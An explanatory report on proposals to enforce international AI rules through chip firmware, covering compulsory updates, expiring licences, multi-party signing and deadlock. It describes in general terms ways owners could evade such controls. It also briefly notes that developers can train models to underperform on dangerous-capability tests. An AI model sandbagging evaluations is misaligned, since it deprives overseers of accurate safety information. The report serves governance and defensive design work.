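# Enforcing International AI Rules Through Chip Firmware: Compulsory Updates and How They Could Be Enforced

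## What an AI rulebook enforced by chips is, and why it has to be updated

A chip-enforced AI rulebook is a proposed set of international rules for building and using AI systems. States would agree on the rules, and the chips that do the computing would block any work that breaks them. The rules would be built into the chips' firmware, the low-level code that operates a device's hardware. Because both the rules and the code go out of date, chip makers would also have to supply new firmware, and owners would have to install it by a deadline.

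AI chips are processors built for training or running AI models, and most of them are in data centres. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called weights, through a huge amount of calculation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs need many thousands of these chips at once, and only a few countries take part in making the most advanced ones, so the chips look like a practical place to apply rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a simple example of such a rule, under which chips would not train a model above a certain amount of computing unless the model passes safety checks. They call the whole set of rules a "ruleset", which means the same as "rulebook".

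### Signatures, versions and proof

Suppose an AI chip in a data centre runs version 7 of its firmware, which has a flaw that lets the owner get round the compute limit. The maker has just released version 8, which fixes the flaw.

The maker uses a secret private key to compute a number, called a digital signature, from the version 8 file and attaches it to the file. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. If anyone alters even one character of the file, the check fails.

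Secure boot performs that check at start-up, so the chip runs only firmware with a valid signature. If an owner edits the compute limit out of version 8, the chip will not load the edited file. iPhones and MacBooks are everyday examples, with a security module that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems, according to a 2024 primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Physical attacks can still defeat the check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how a well-timed jolt of voltage can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned code.

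Secure boot does not block version 7, because its signature is genuine. With rollback protection, the chip keeps a number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher version number, so once the stored number reaches 7, the owner cannot go back to version 7.

Attestation lets an outsider check which firmware version a chip is running. The chip uses its own private key to sign a report of its identity and firmware. An inspector in another country can then check the report without having to trust the chip's owner. Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that the chips in its data centres are sound, according to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024).

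A chip with all of these features can still run version 7 forever. The features stop the owner from installing fake firmware, reverting to an older version or lying about which version is installed, but they don't make the owner update to version 8.

### From export controls to flexHEG

The idea of closing that gap grew out of a narrower problem, the smuggling of American AI chips to China. In January 2024, CNAS proposed building the enforcement of export controls into the chips, and mentioned international agreements as a later use. Its design centres on a security module that checks whether the chip has valid, current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence, which is a signed permission to run that expires. If either is missing, the module blocks the chip. When someone finds a vulnerability, users would therefore have "no choice but to update". CNAS thought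 leading firms could make the hardware secure enough in 18 months to four years.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, went much further. It argues that law usually punishes people after they break a rule, which is little use if the breach causes a catastrophe, so it calls for hardware that makes it technically impossible for any party to break the rules alone. Nobody should be able to bypass the hardware's check without wrecking the device, even by sophisticated physical tampering, and decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo's goal was to have working prototypes by the end of 2025.

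ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, then commissioned three reports, which appeared in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview and credits the original concept to co-author David Dalrymple. The other two reports, by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, cover the engineering and the international uses. Aarne had also co-written the CNAS report. Work on rival designs has continued. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks inside each chip, because a physical attacker might defeat a firmware mechanism at a single point.

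A flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, adds a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small auxiliary processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, as well as some of the chip's internal state, and it can encrypt and sign what leaves. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be open source so that rival states can examine it for hidden controls. The enclosure surrounds both processors and has sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. When the sensors detect a breach, the enclosure wipes the secret keys, and it can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. The circuit that does this is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger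 it remotely.

The enclosure is the most worrying part. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break today's best enclosures, and they find the cost of each break hard to estimate. That cost matters because a state that wants to train a large forbidden model has to open a great many chips, whereas a thief who wants to copy a finished model may need to open only one.

### What the example rule would require

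Enforcing the compute rule mostly requires counting operations. A large training run is spread over many chips, each doing ordinary-looking arithmetic, so no single guarantee processor can measure the total. Petrie and Aarne sketch a scheme in which each processor counts the operations on its own chip and attaches a log to any data it sends on. The receiving processor merges that log with its own.

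The log has to keep a separate entry for every chip, because a single running total can count the same work twice. Suppose that chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and passes it back. If A then added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. With separate entries, each chip keeps the highest count it has for every chip, and the total is the sum of those counts. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips already exchange.

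A developer could still cheat by stopping a run just below the limit, taking the half-trained model out, and feeding it back in as if it were fresh data. To counter this, the guarantee processors could require an auditor to confirm where outside data came from, or impose a delay. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP this way would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

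Checking a model's safety is much harder than measuring how much computing was used. A guarantee processor could confirm that a specific test was run on a specific model, but a developer can train a model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call robust testing a very difficult open problem. So a first rulebook would probably be stricter about the amount of computing than about safety.

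### Checking compliance or enforcing it

The same hardware could support two different kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, states agree on norms and use the guarantee processors to prove that they are following them. A state that breaks the norms or stops supplying proof can expect the others to retaliate, perhaps by abandoning the norms too. The chips do not block anything, so a developer could take a training run past the limit without any safety checks, but could not then produce a certificate of compliance. Under a rulebook-based agreement, the chips would stop the run at the limit. They would accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large share of them, had signed the rules.

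Whether chips are used to verify compliance or to enforce the rules determines how well the hardware must resist tampering. For verification, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough, because inspectors can find the damage later, but enforcement requires one that disables the chip before an attacker gets through. The choice also determines whether updates have to be compulsory. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient for chips that only attest, since the attestation shows which set of guarantees it refers to. If chips enforce the rules, however, an owner who dislikes a new rule could choose not to install the update.

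Enforcing the rules through chips is attractive because no state can rewrite the firmware alone, so none can leave the agreement suddenly. A state with its own chip factories could still leave by making chips without the enforcement hardware, but that takes time and gives the others warning. Aarne and Petrie, however, describe a failure that they think could make such agreements unacceptable to important states. One state finds a flaw that frees a very large number of its chips, then refuses to sign any change to the rules, which leaves it the only state not bound by them.

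A chip also can't detect what the result of a computation will be used for. The same computation may find a software vulnerability for someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to exploit it. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider a combined approach more promising, in which the rulebook forbids training certain especially dangerous models outright and developers share verified test results for other powerful ones.

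In Dalrymple's original concept, which made no such compromises, the chips would check everything themselves, using bug-free software and an enclosure nobody could breach, and no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. The rulebook would also limit what future rulebooks could contain, so that no update could turn the chips into surveillance tools. Petrie and colleagues, who developed the flexHEG proposal and include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not achieve this, partly because new hardware would need occasional inspection and inspectors would need a register of chips. They suggest that the best way to keep the spirit of the idea is probably to use flexHEGs for verification, perhaps with voluntary commitments by owners, and to have no forced updates.

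### Why the rules have to change

Anyone who wants chips to enforce rules has to plan for updates. Firmware has bugs, and Aarne and Petrie expect patches to be necessary just to keep the code doing what the states originally intended. A bug in enforcement code is worse than most because it exists on every chip that runs the same version. A patch helps only if it reaches all those chips, including those whose owners benefit from the bug.

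The compute limit would become outdated even if the code were perfect, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for some dangerous capability halves every year. A limit L would then have to fall to L/2ᵗ after t years to keep covering that capability, so a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years.

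Critics take this as a reason to give up on compute limits. Aarne and Petrie answer that the same advances also make the largest training runs more powerful, so whoever has the most computing power stays ahead and can use better models to defend against what smaller actors build. On this view, it is enough to govern the most advanced models at any given time. But this assumes that defences are possible and will arrive in time, which is a lot to assume for every kind of threat. Either way, the limit has to change, downwards if the aim is to keep a particular capability scarce, and quite possibly upwards if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models.

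New ways of building models can also open loopholes. In a "mixture of experts" system, several neural networks each handle the inputs that suit them best. A developer could train the networks separately, each below the limit, and Petrie and colleagues see no straightforward way for a chip to detect that the network it is training is part of a larger system. They suggest adjusting the limits to allow for this. The right adjustment depends on how well such systems turn out to perform, so nobody can set it in advance.

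States may also find that they initially misjudged the danger. Aarne and Petrie would like to start with fairly permissive rules and add restrictions if new evidence supports particular fears. Adding restrictions later requires compulsory updates. If rules could only loosen, an arrangement they call a ratchet, owners would install each new version because it gave them more freedom. A tighter rule gives owners a reason to keep the old version, so designs that enforce updates add firmware that expires or licences that require a recent version.

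Opinions differ on how often the rules would need to change. Petrie and colleagues mention an update every three months. In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) wanted rules that could change perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could also use the chips to respond to an AI emergency.

### Where governments stand in December 2026

No agreement of this kind is known to be in force, and there is no public sign that governments are negotiating one. The United States and China, whose participation such a scheme would need most, have begun to talk about AI in more general terms. Shortly before their leaders met in September 2026, Campbell wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that there was more room for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The meeting produced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and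 a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to government statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI, and that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that would work in practice. A chip-enforced rulebook would need far more than this, starting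 with exact limits, written as code, that both governments were willing to sign.

No working scheme exists, so the evidence about compulsory updates is indirect. Engineers have published designs and built some of the parts, and game theorists have modelled whether states would keep to an agreement. Treaty proposals describe how inspections might work, and counts of existing chips give an idea of how much hardware a rulebook would not cover. The only practical experience comes from related fields, where laws already require manufacturers to supply updates and some updates to aircraft, vehicles and computers have been compulsory. The owners of those machines rarely had a government's resources for resisting an update.

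## Design studies: how a chip can refuse to run without the latest rules

Suppose two rival states agree to lower the compute limit, and version 9 of the firmware contains the new limit. If state A updates its chips immediately and state B waits, B can continue training runs that A's chips now block. A can't go back to version 8, because rollback protection makes every installation permanent. Both states can foresee this, so each has a reason to wait for the other to update first.

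Aarne and Petrie cite delayed installation as one reason to make updates compulsory. A state could quietly put off an update until its rivals had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rule. Dropping rollback protection would not help, because a state could then install version 9, send the others an attestation as proof, and secretly return to version 8.

A gentler approach would be to leave installation to the owners, require them to attest to the firmware version on each chip, and threaten to retaliate against any state that fell behind. Aarne and Petrie think this could work in some cases. But attestation only covers the chips that an owner presents. If a state reports that some of its chips went missing in transit, other states can't tell whether those chips are lost or are running outdated firmware in a secret data centre.

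Attestation also doesn't stop an out-of-date chip from running. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a study of ways to check where exported chips are and who uses them, acknowledges that its own methods likewise detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own. The other states would have to decide whether the delay in updating was deliberate and then agree on a response, and by then the forbidden training run might be over.

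States could reduce the risk by updating in turns. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for voluntary commitments, where each side would bind one batch of its devices, wait for the other side to do the same, and repeat. Neither side would ever be far ahead of the other. This would be slow, though, and wouldn't reveal chips that one side had hidden.

### The gap that rollback protection leaves

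Waiting can also help an owner exploit a bug. A chip might spend a year in a warehouse with version 5 installed. Meanwhile, version 7 turns out to have a flaw that lets owners get round the compute limit, and the maker fixes it in version 8. Chips that run version 8 cannot go back to version 7, but the warehouse chip can still install it, because 7 is higher than 5 and the signature on version 7 is genuine.

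Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a single flawed release could therefore stay useful indefinitely to anyone who last updated their chips before it came out. He recommends testing each version thoroughly and, if a flaw still gets through, telling owners to install the fix and raise the version number stored in the chip. Honest owners would presumably do that, but an owner who had kept chips on old firmware to exploit such a flaw would not. If the firmware were open source, as the flexHEG designers want, that owner could identify the flaw by comparing the code of versions 7 and 8.

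The chip's own memory can't solve this, because nothing in it shows that a newer version exists. Sending the chip a command to stop wouldn't work either, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that runs out unless someone renews it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses the same principle, known as a deadman's switch, because the chips to be stopped may be offline, shielded and in unknown places. If the owner blocks all incoming messages, the permission runs out and the chip stops working.

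Engineers have proposed two ways to apply this to updates. Either the firmware expires, or the chip needs a separate operating licence that expires.

### Firmware that expires

Under Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every firmware version has an update lifetime written into it, for example three months. The approvers sign the new version and the owner loads it onto the chip. The guarantee processor checks the signatures, installs the version and tracks its lifetime with an onboard clock. If the lifetime runs out before the owner installs a newer version, the processor locks the AI chip or, in some variants, switches it to a more restrictive fallback rulebook.

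The approvers can set a longer or shorter lifetime with each release as circumstances change. But a chip that still runs version 8 keeps its old deadline, even if version 9 has a shorter lifetime.

The start of the lifetime also matters. If it starts on installation, the owner of the warehouse chip can install the flawed version 7 a year late and still use it for three months. Giving version 7 the same expiry date on every chip would prevent this. It would also limit delayed installation of new versions, because every chip would have to stop using the old rules by the same day. But if the replacement version were faulty or late, every chip could stop working on that day, unless the approvers could extend the old version.

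The idea of a compulsory update every three months goes back at least to *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an early account of flexHEG. Owners would worry about having to accept whatever rules came next, so the report suggested requiring several parties' signatures or keeping a fallback rulebook. It also proposed that the chips work without reporting back to anyone. A regulator would have to send them almost nothing except new firmware, which owners could compile themselves from the published code.

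Expiring firmware is of limited use against hidden chips, because the operator of a secret data centre could install the new version like any other owner. The chips would then follow the new rules, but no other state would know where they were. Expiring firmware also requires regular new versions, even when neither the rules nor the code has changed.

### Licences that require a recent version

An operating licence separates a chip's permission to run from its firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring chips to get a new licence at regular intervals, with each licence specifying a minimum firmware version. Once the maker had fixed the flaw in version 7, the licensing authority would set the minimum to 8 in all new licences. The owner of the warehouse chip could still install version 7, but no new licence would let the chip run with it.

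The licensing scheme that CNAS proposed for export controls is also known as offline licensing. RAND, an American research institute, also described it, and Petrie then worked out a detailed design. His licence is a small file containing one chip's identity, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work) and the authority's signature. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

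If the minimum version is added to Petrie's design, the chip goes through roughly these steps:

1. At start-up, secure boot checks the maker's signature on the firmware, and rollback protection checks the version number.
2. The chip looks in its memory for an unused licence. The licence must match the chip's identity, have a higher number than any licence the chip has already used, contain a plausible allowance and carry the authority's signature.
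3. The chip compares the minimum version in the licence with the version it is running. If its firmware is too old, it stays blocked until the owner installs an update.
4. The chip permanently records the licence number as used. Only then does it add the allowance to its meter and start work.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Each step blocks a particular way of cheating. The chip's identity prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. In step 4, the chip records the number before it adds the allowance, because otherwise the owner could cut the power between the two and use the licence again.

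The minimum version has its own weakness, because it relies on the old firmware to do the comparison in step 3. If the flaw in version 7 is bad enough, an owner may be able to skip the comparison and the rest of the licence check. The authority could instead do the checking itself, by withholding a licence until the chip has attested that it runs version 8. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes licences of this general kind, with renewal depending on what a chip reports about its activity, location or compliance with other limits.

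In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a later design by Petrie, small security circuits inside each chip check licences themselves, using a public key built into the wiring. An owner can't disable them by exploiting a firmware bug. But the circuits check only that a licence is genuine, so the authority would still need other evidence of which firmware the chip was running.

Licences also give the authority a way to deal with missing chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that has genuinely lost some chips could rebuild trust by showing that those chips will get no more licences. Once their last licences had run out, the chips could not work, wherever they were. This requires no inspection of the chips, but it requires proof that nobody has secretly issued a licence. Petrie and colleagues consider it harder to prove this than to prove that someone has issued one.

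An authority that can switch off missing chips can also switch off chips that aren't missing. Some advocates see this as the main attraction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents licensing as a "pause button" that would let governments halt large-scale AI development on chips already in use. This is more power than a scheme needs just to keep firmware up to date, and Aarne and Petrie warn that governments could abuse it. Expiring firmware applies the same deadline to everyone and gives the approvers less scope to single out an owner.

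An expired licence could slow a chip rather than stop it. Under the RAND scheme, chips without a valid licence would fall to 1% of their normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). An owner who missed a deadline by accident could keep some basic services going. The protection would weaken as the number of expired chips grew, because at 1% performance 10,000 chips would do the work of 100, but a million would do the work of 10,000.

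*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Only three include firmware-based licensing, while seven include on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten see licensing mainly as a way to reduce the ongoing work of inspectors, who would otherwise need regular access to the chips.

### Clocks, counters and saved-up licences

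A chip needs a clock to tell when a 90-day licence has expired. A real-time clock keeps track of the date even when the chip is off, so it needs its own power source, as well as protection from tampering by the owner. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report based on a workshop of security, AI and policy researchers, warn that someone might slow the clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. Sensors could detect this and wipe the keys the chip needs for licensing, but a false alarm would then disable an honest owner's chip.

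Petrie's design counts clock cycles instead. All AI chips can do this, and they probably have several internal clocks that the firmware could compare to detect tampering. However, a cycle counter measures use rather than elapsed time, so an owner could obtain a licence worth 90 days of work in January, leave the chip idle, and start using it in July. If the rules had changed in April, the chip would still accept the January licence, because that licence contains the old minimum version. Four saved licences would allow almost a year of work under the old rules.

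Petrie therefore suggests that the authority issue more licences only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports for the same reason. If the chip has a real-time clock, the licence could instead include a date after which the chip will not activate it, as O'Gara and colleagues propose.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a different design, in which circuits on the chip generate large random numbers and the owner passes them to the authority. The authority signs licences that are valid only for those numbers. The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an owner who wanted to save it up would have to keep the chip switched on and idle.

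Random numbers also save memory, because Petrie's earlier design requires the chip to keep a permanent record of the licences it has used. The safest place for that record is a set of microscopic fuses, which the chip can blow but nobody can restore. Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and used one for each licence, they would last less than two years with weekly licences and almost 25 years with 90-day licences. Restarts would shorten both periods, because the chip loses the rest of its current allowance when it powers off.

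These precautions are awkward for air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. Getting licences in is easy enough, because the chip can check a licence offline and someone can bring in the file on a physical drive. Petrie and Aarne also suggest data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, so that licences can enter a site without creating a route for secrets to leave.

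But a usage report, an attestation or a random number has to leave the data centre. The operator of a military data centre would have to let a message out at each renewal and check that it contained nothing secret. A licence with an activation date avoids this because the chip doesn't have to reply, so a tamper-resistant clock could be worth the extra trouble for such sites.

### How long a version or licence should last

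Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first firmware versions might last about one month, so that fixes for early bugs reach every chip quickly. Later versions could last longer as the firmware became more stable, and Aarne and Petrie usually give three months as an example. Lifetimes might have to shorten again if AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision. These figures are examples and are not based on calculations.

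The table compares 90-day and 30-day licences for an illustrative 10,000 chips whose licence expiry dates are evenly spread. The rules change on day 0, and every licence issued from then on requires the new firmware. The example assumes that owners update only when they have to, that they have no saved-up licences, and that a clock measures the licence period.

| | 90-day licences | 30-day licences |
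|---|---|---|
| Chips on old rules at day 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| At day 15 | about 8,333 | 5,000 |
| At day 30 | about 6,667 | 0 |
| At day 60 | about 3,333 | 0 |
| At day 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total time on old rules | 450,000 chip-days | 150,000 chip-days |
| Renewals per year | about 40,600 | about 121,700 |

After the rules change, N chips with L-day licences can run for a total of N × L/2 chip-days on their existing licences, because the average chip has half its licence left. Cutting the licence period to a third cuts this total to a third and triples the number of renewals.

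Whether 450,000 chip-days is enough for a forbidden training run depends on the rule. Suppose the new rule lowers the limit on a training run from 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Under 90-day licences, the chips on old rules could then do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for one run above the new limit if their owners pooled all of it. Under 30-day licences they could do only about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is not enough. With ten times as many chips, they could do enough for a forbidden run even under 30-day licences.

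The illustration also assumes that the change comes as a surprise. International negotiations usually give plenty of warning, and owners who saw a stricter rule coming could all renew the day before. Every chip would then have a full 90 days left, and the total would double to 900,000 chip-days. The authority could prevent this by refusing early renewals, or by issuing shorter licences while a change was under discussion. With expiring firmware, the approvers could schedule the change for the day the old version expired.

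Shorter licence periods mean more work, especially for operators. Petrie expects that operators could automate most of the reporting and licence entry, but an air-gapped site might need a delivery for every renewal, or about twelve a year with 30-day licences and four with 90-day ones. The authority would also have to issue licences more often. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* includes a calculation that assumes two licences a day for each security circuit. With 1,000 circuits on each of a million chips, the authority would have to issue two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second.

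Frequent renewal also makes the chips more dependent on the authority. If a network failure cuts off licences, even compliant chips will stop. Under the same design, licences should therefore last at least a few days, so that operators have time to restore the connection or bring in licences another way. The design also calls for backup copies of the authority's signing keys in several places, because losing all the keys would disable the chips permanently.

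Renewing a licence is much less work than installing firmware, so licences are better suited to cases where deadlines have to be short. An operator could renew licences every month and install new firmware only when the minimum version went up. With one-month firmware lifetimes, the makers would have to produce, test and get signatures for twelve versions a year, and the operators would have to install them all. Short lifetimes get fixes to chips faster but leave less time to test the fixes, and each new version could introduce new bugs.

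Neither design can do much right away about a newly discovered flaw. The authority can raise the minimum version in the next licence, but it can't recall the licences that chips already hold. If devices need a new licence every three months, their owners can ignore an update for that long. Petrie and Aarne accept this delay as part of the design.

### Estimates without a working system

All of this comes from reasoning about designs, because nobody has run such a system at scale. In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a chip maker could build a firmware-only proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. In April 2026, Ansari still described hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. The closest commercial example that Ansari and O'Gara et al. mention is Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences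 to unlock extra chip features. Its customers want those features, so it is a poor guide to owners who would rather avoid the new version.

O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much work each licence should allow and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. More analysis would help with the first question, but the second depends on how often renewals fail in practice. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about ten chips in each round, which its operators could probably work around. If one in 100 failed, it would lose 1,000, and a large training run might have to stop every month. The design studies give no measured failure rate, so they don't show which case is more realistic.

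## Design studies: who approves a rule change, and what happens when they disagree

If a chip's firmware or licence can expire, the chip keeps working only if somebody signs a replacement. A government that held the only signing key could impose any rules it liked on other countries' chips, or disable those chips by refusing to sign. The flexHEG designs therefore split the power to sign among several governments.

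Petrie and Aarne have published a short piece of example code that shows how a chip could check for joint approval. The chip stores a list of n authorised signers with their public keys, and a number k, which is how many of them must sign. When the owner loads a new firmware file together with its signatures, the chip takes these steps:

1. It computes a hash of the file, a fixed-length number that changes if anyone alters the file.
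2. It goes through the signatures one by one, skipping any from a signer who is not on the list or whose signature it has already counted.
3. It uses the signer's public key to check each remaining signature against the hash, and counts the valid ones.
4. It accepts the file as soon as the count reaches k. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the file.

With five signers and k = 4, an owner who has only three signatures can't reach four by submitting one of them twice. The chip checks the signatures offline, so it doesn't matter who delivers the file.

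Other proposals besides flexHEG also divide approval among several parties. *Governable AI* (2025), a separate design for hardware that enforces rules on AI systems, would let any M of N authorised people approve the rules, much as a majority does in a parliament. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already suggested digital "votes" and "vetoes" over individual training runs, which would start only when every party had signed. Signers would then need some information about each run, which developers may want to keep secret, whereas the signers of a rulebook only have to read the published code.

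An update can also change the list of signers and the number of signatures required, k. If four signatures out of five are enough, four signers can approve a version that removes the fifth. Requiring all five signatures lets each signer block their own removal.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for small changes. A new version of the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a fixed range, such as a compute limit between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Requiring fewer signatures for urgent bug fixes would be risky, because a fix changes the code itself and the chip cannot distinguish a repair from a new rule.

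### Unanimity or voting

In the basic design by Aarne and Petrie, the approvers are a small group of major states or blocs, all of which must sign every new version. Chip makers would install the approvers' public keys during assembly. Smaller states could share one place in the group, which would give them some influence and a reason to join.

Unanimity is a strong protection against abuse, because each approver can block a rule that would mainly serve another's political aims. But it also lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are. Suppose five approvers are negotiating a lower compute limit, and the lowest limits they would sign are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If all five must sign, the limit can't go below 8 × 10²⁵. If four signatures are enough, it can fall to 5 × 10²⁵, and with three, to 3 × 10²⁵. Under unanimity, adding a sixth approver could raise the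 lowest possible limit but couldn't reduce it. Negotiations would probably also take longer, while the technology kept changing.

The main alternative is to let states vote, perhaps with more votes for some than for others. Aarne and Petrie think even large multinational companies might have enough bargaining power to obtain a vote. The danger is that a coalition could use the rules against one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip or model used mostly there, perhaps to punish the country or make it share its technology. Such a rule wouldn't need to name the country, so a chip could not detect that the rule was unfair.

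If a change needs k of n votes, a state can protect itself by holding n − k + 1 votes, enough to block any change. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, but a state with exactly that many could not block a change, because the others would still have k.) Suppose there are 15 votes and a change needs ten. Two states could each hold the six votes needed for a veto, leaving three votes for the rest of the world. For three states to have vetoes, k would have to be at least 11, and at 11 those three would hold all 15 votes.

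Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, which would make a voting system close to requiring unanimity among those states. But they see an argument for letting a supermajority overrule any state, since this could restrain a country that was becoming too powerful. States might accept the risk of being outvoted if they couldn't predict which of them it would happen to, but the United States and China, as the leading AI powers, could probably predict this fairly well.

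Voting handles a missing signer better than a unanimity rule does. If one approver loses its key, or its government stops responding, a unanimity rule blocks every update, including the one that would replace the key. A system that needs only k of n signatures can lose n − k keys and keep working. Ansari's review lists unresponsive signers among the unsolved problems of joint control over training runs, along with how to choose the signers and manage their keys. It rates such control as speculative, its lowest grade, and reports that no prototype exists.

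Requiring unanimity can also delay a rule change in an emergency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would stop states from building AI capable of destroying humanity. Its governing council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new measure. If waiting would be dangerous, however, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the compute limits at once. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

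The draft doesn't depend on chips to enforce its limits, but a chip-enforced rulebook could have a similar emergency power. The technical body would need its own signing key, which chips would accept only for this kind of change. Rollback protection would prevent a chip that had installed the emergency version from returning to the previous one, so the emergency version would have to include the old limit and switch back to it after 30 days.

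### Deadlock

Suppose version 8 expires on 1 April and the approvers haven't agreed on version 9. Every chip covered by the agreement then locks, whatever its owner was using it for. As the date approaches, an approver that depends less on AI chips than the others can demand concessions in return for its signature.

An approver that has found a way round the rules has even more to gain by refusing to sign version 9. Before 1 April, its own chips can do forbidden training runs while its rivals' chips can't. If it refuses to sign, its rivals' chips stop working altogether while its own keep working. Aarne and Petrie consider this case particularly dangerous.

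They propose letting a smaller number of approvers extend the life of the current version. One signature might be enough, or the design might require a majority. The old rules would then stay in force while the approvers kept negotiating. Any flaws in version 8 would also remain, so the approver that had freed its chips would keep its advantage, but it could no longer shut down everyone else's chips.

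Extensions create a new way to cheat. Suppose all the approvers sign version 9, which has a lower compute limit, and one of them also secretly signs an extension of version 8 for some of its own data centres. The chips there have no information that version 9 exists, so they verify the signature on the extension and keep applying the old limit.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but it also makes it easier to block an extension that everyone else needs. If an extension takes m of n signatures, any m approvers can keep the old rules alive. To block an extension, enough approvers must refuse to leave fewer than m willing to sign, which takes n − m + 1. The two numbers always add up to n + 1:

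m + (n − m + 1) = n + 1

| Approvers (n) | Signatures needed to extend (m) | Approvers needed to keep old rules alive | Approvers needed to block an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Under unanimity, any approver can block a new version, so a group that can also block extensions can lock every chip. With three approvers and a majority rule, two could threaten to do this unless the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such pressure if the demand were for safer AI or a fairer share of its benefits.

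If extending the old rules takes a majority of an odd number of approvers, abusively extending them and abusively blocking an extension are equally hard. Going from three approvers to five raises the number needed for either abuse from two to three, but it adds two more vetoes over new rules. The extra approvers help only if they act independently. If three of the five are close allies, they can extend the old rules or block an extension whenever they like.

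A two-member council like the one in the draft treaty can require either one signature or both for an extension. If one is enough, either country can secretly keep the old rules, but if both must sign, either country can lock all the chips by refusing.

The number of required signatures matters for operating licences too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could need a signature from any one of several governments, from a majority or from all of them. If any one government can issue a licence, all of them must refuse before an owner's chips stop, which protects owners well. But a government could then keep licensing chips that it had reported missing, and set the minimum version as low as it liked. If every government must sign, each of them can switch off any chip in the world by refusing to sign.

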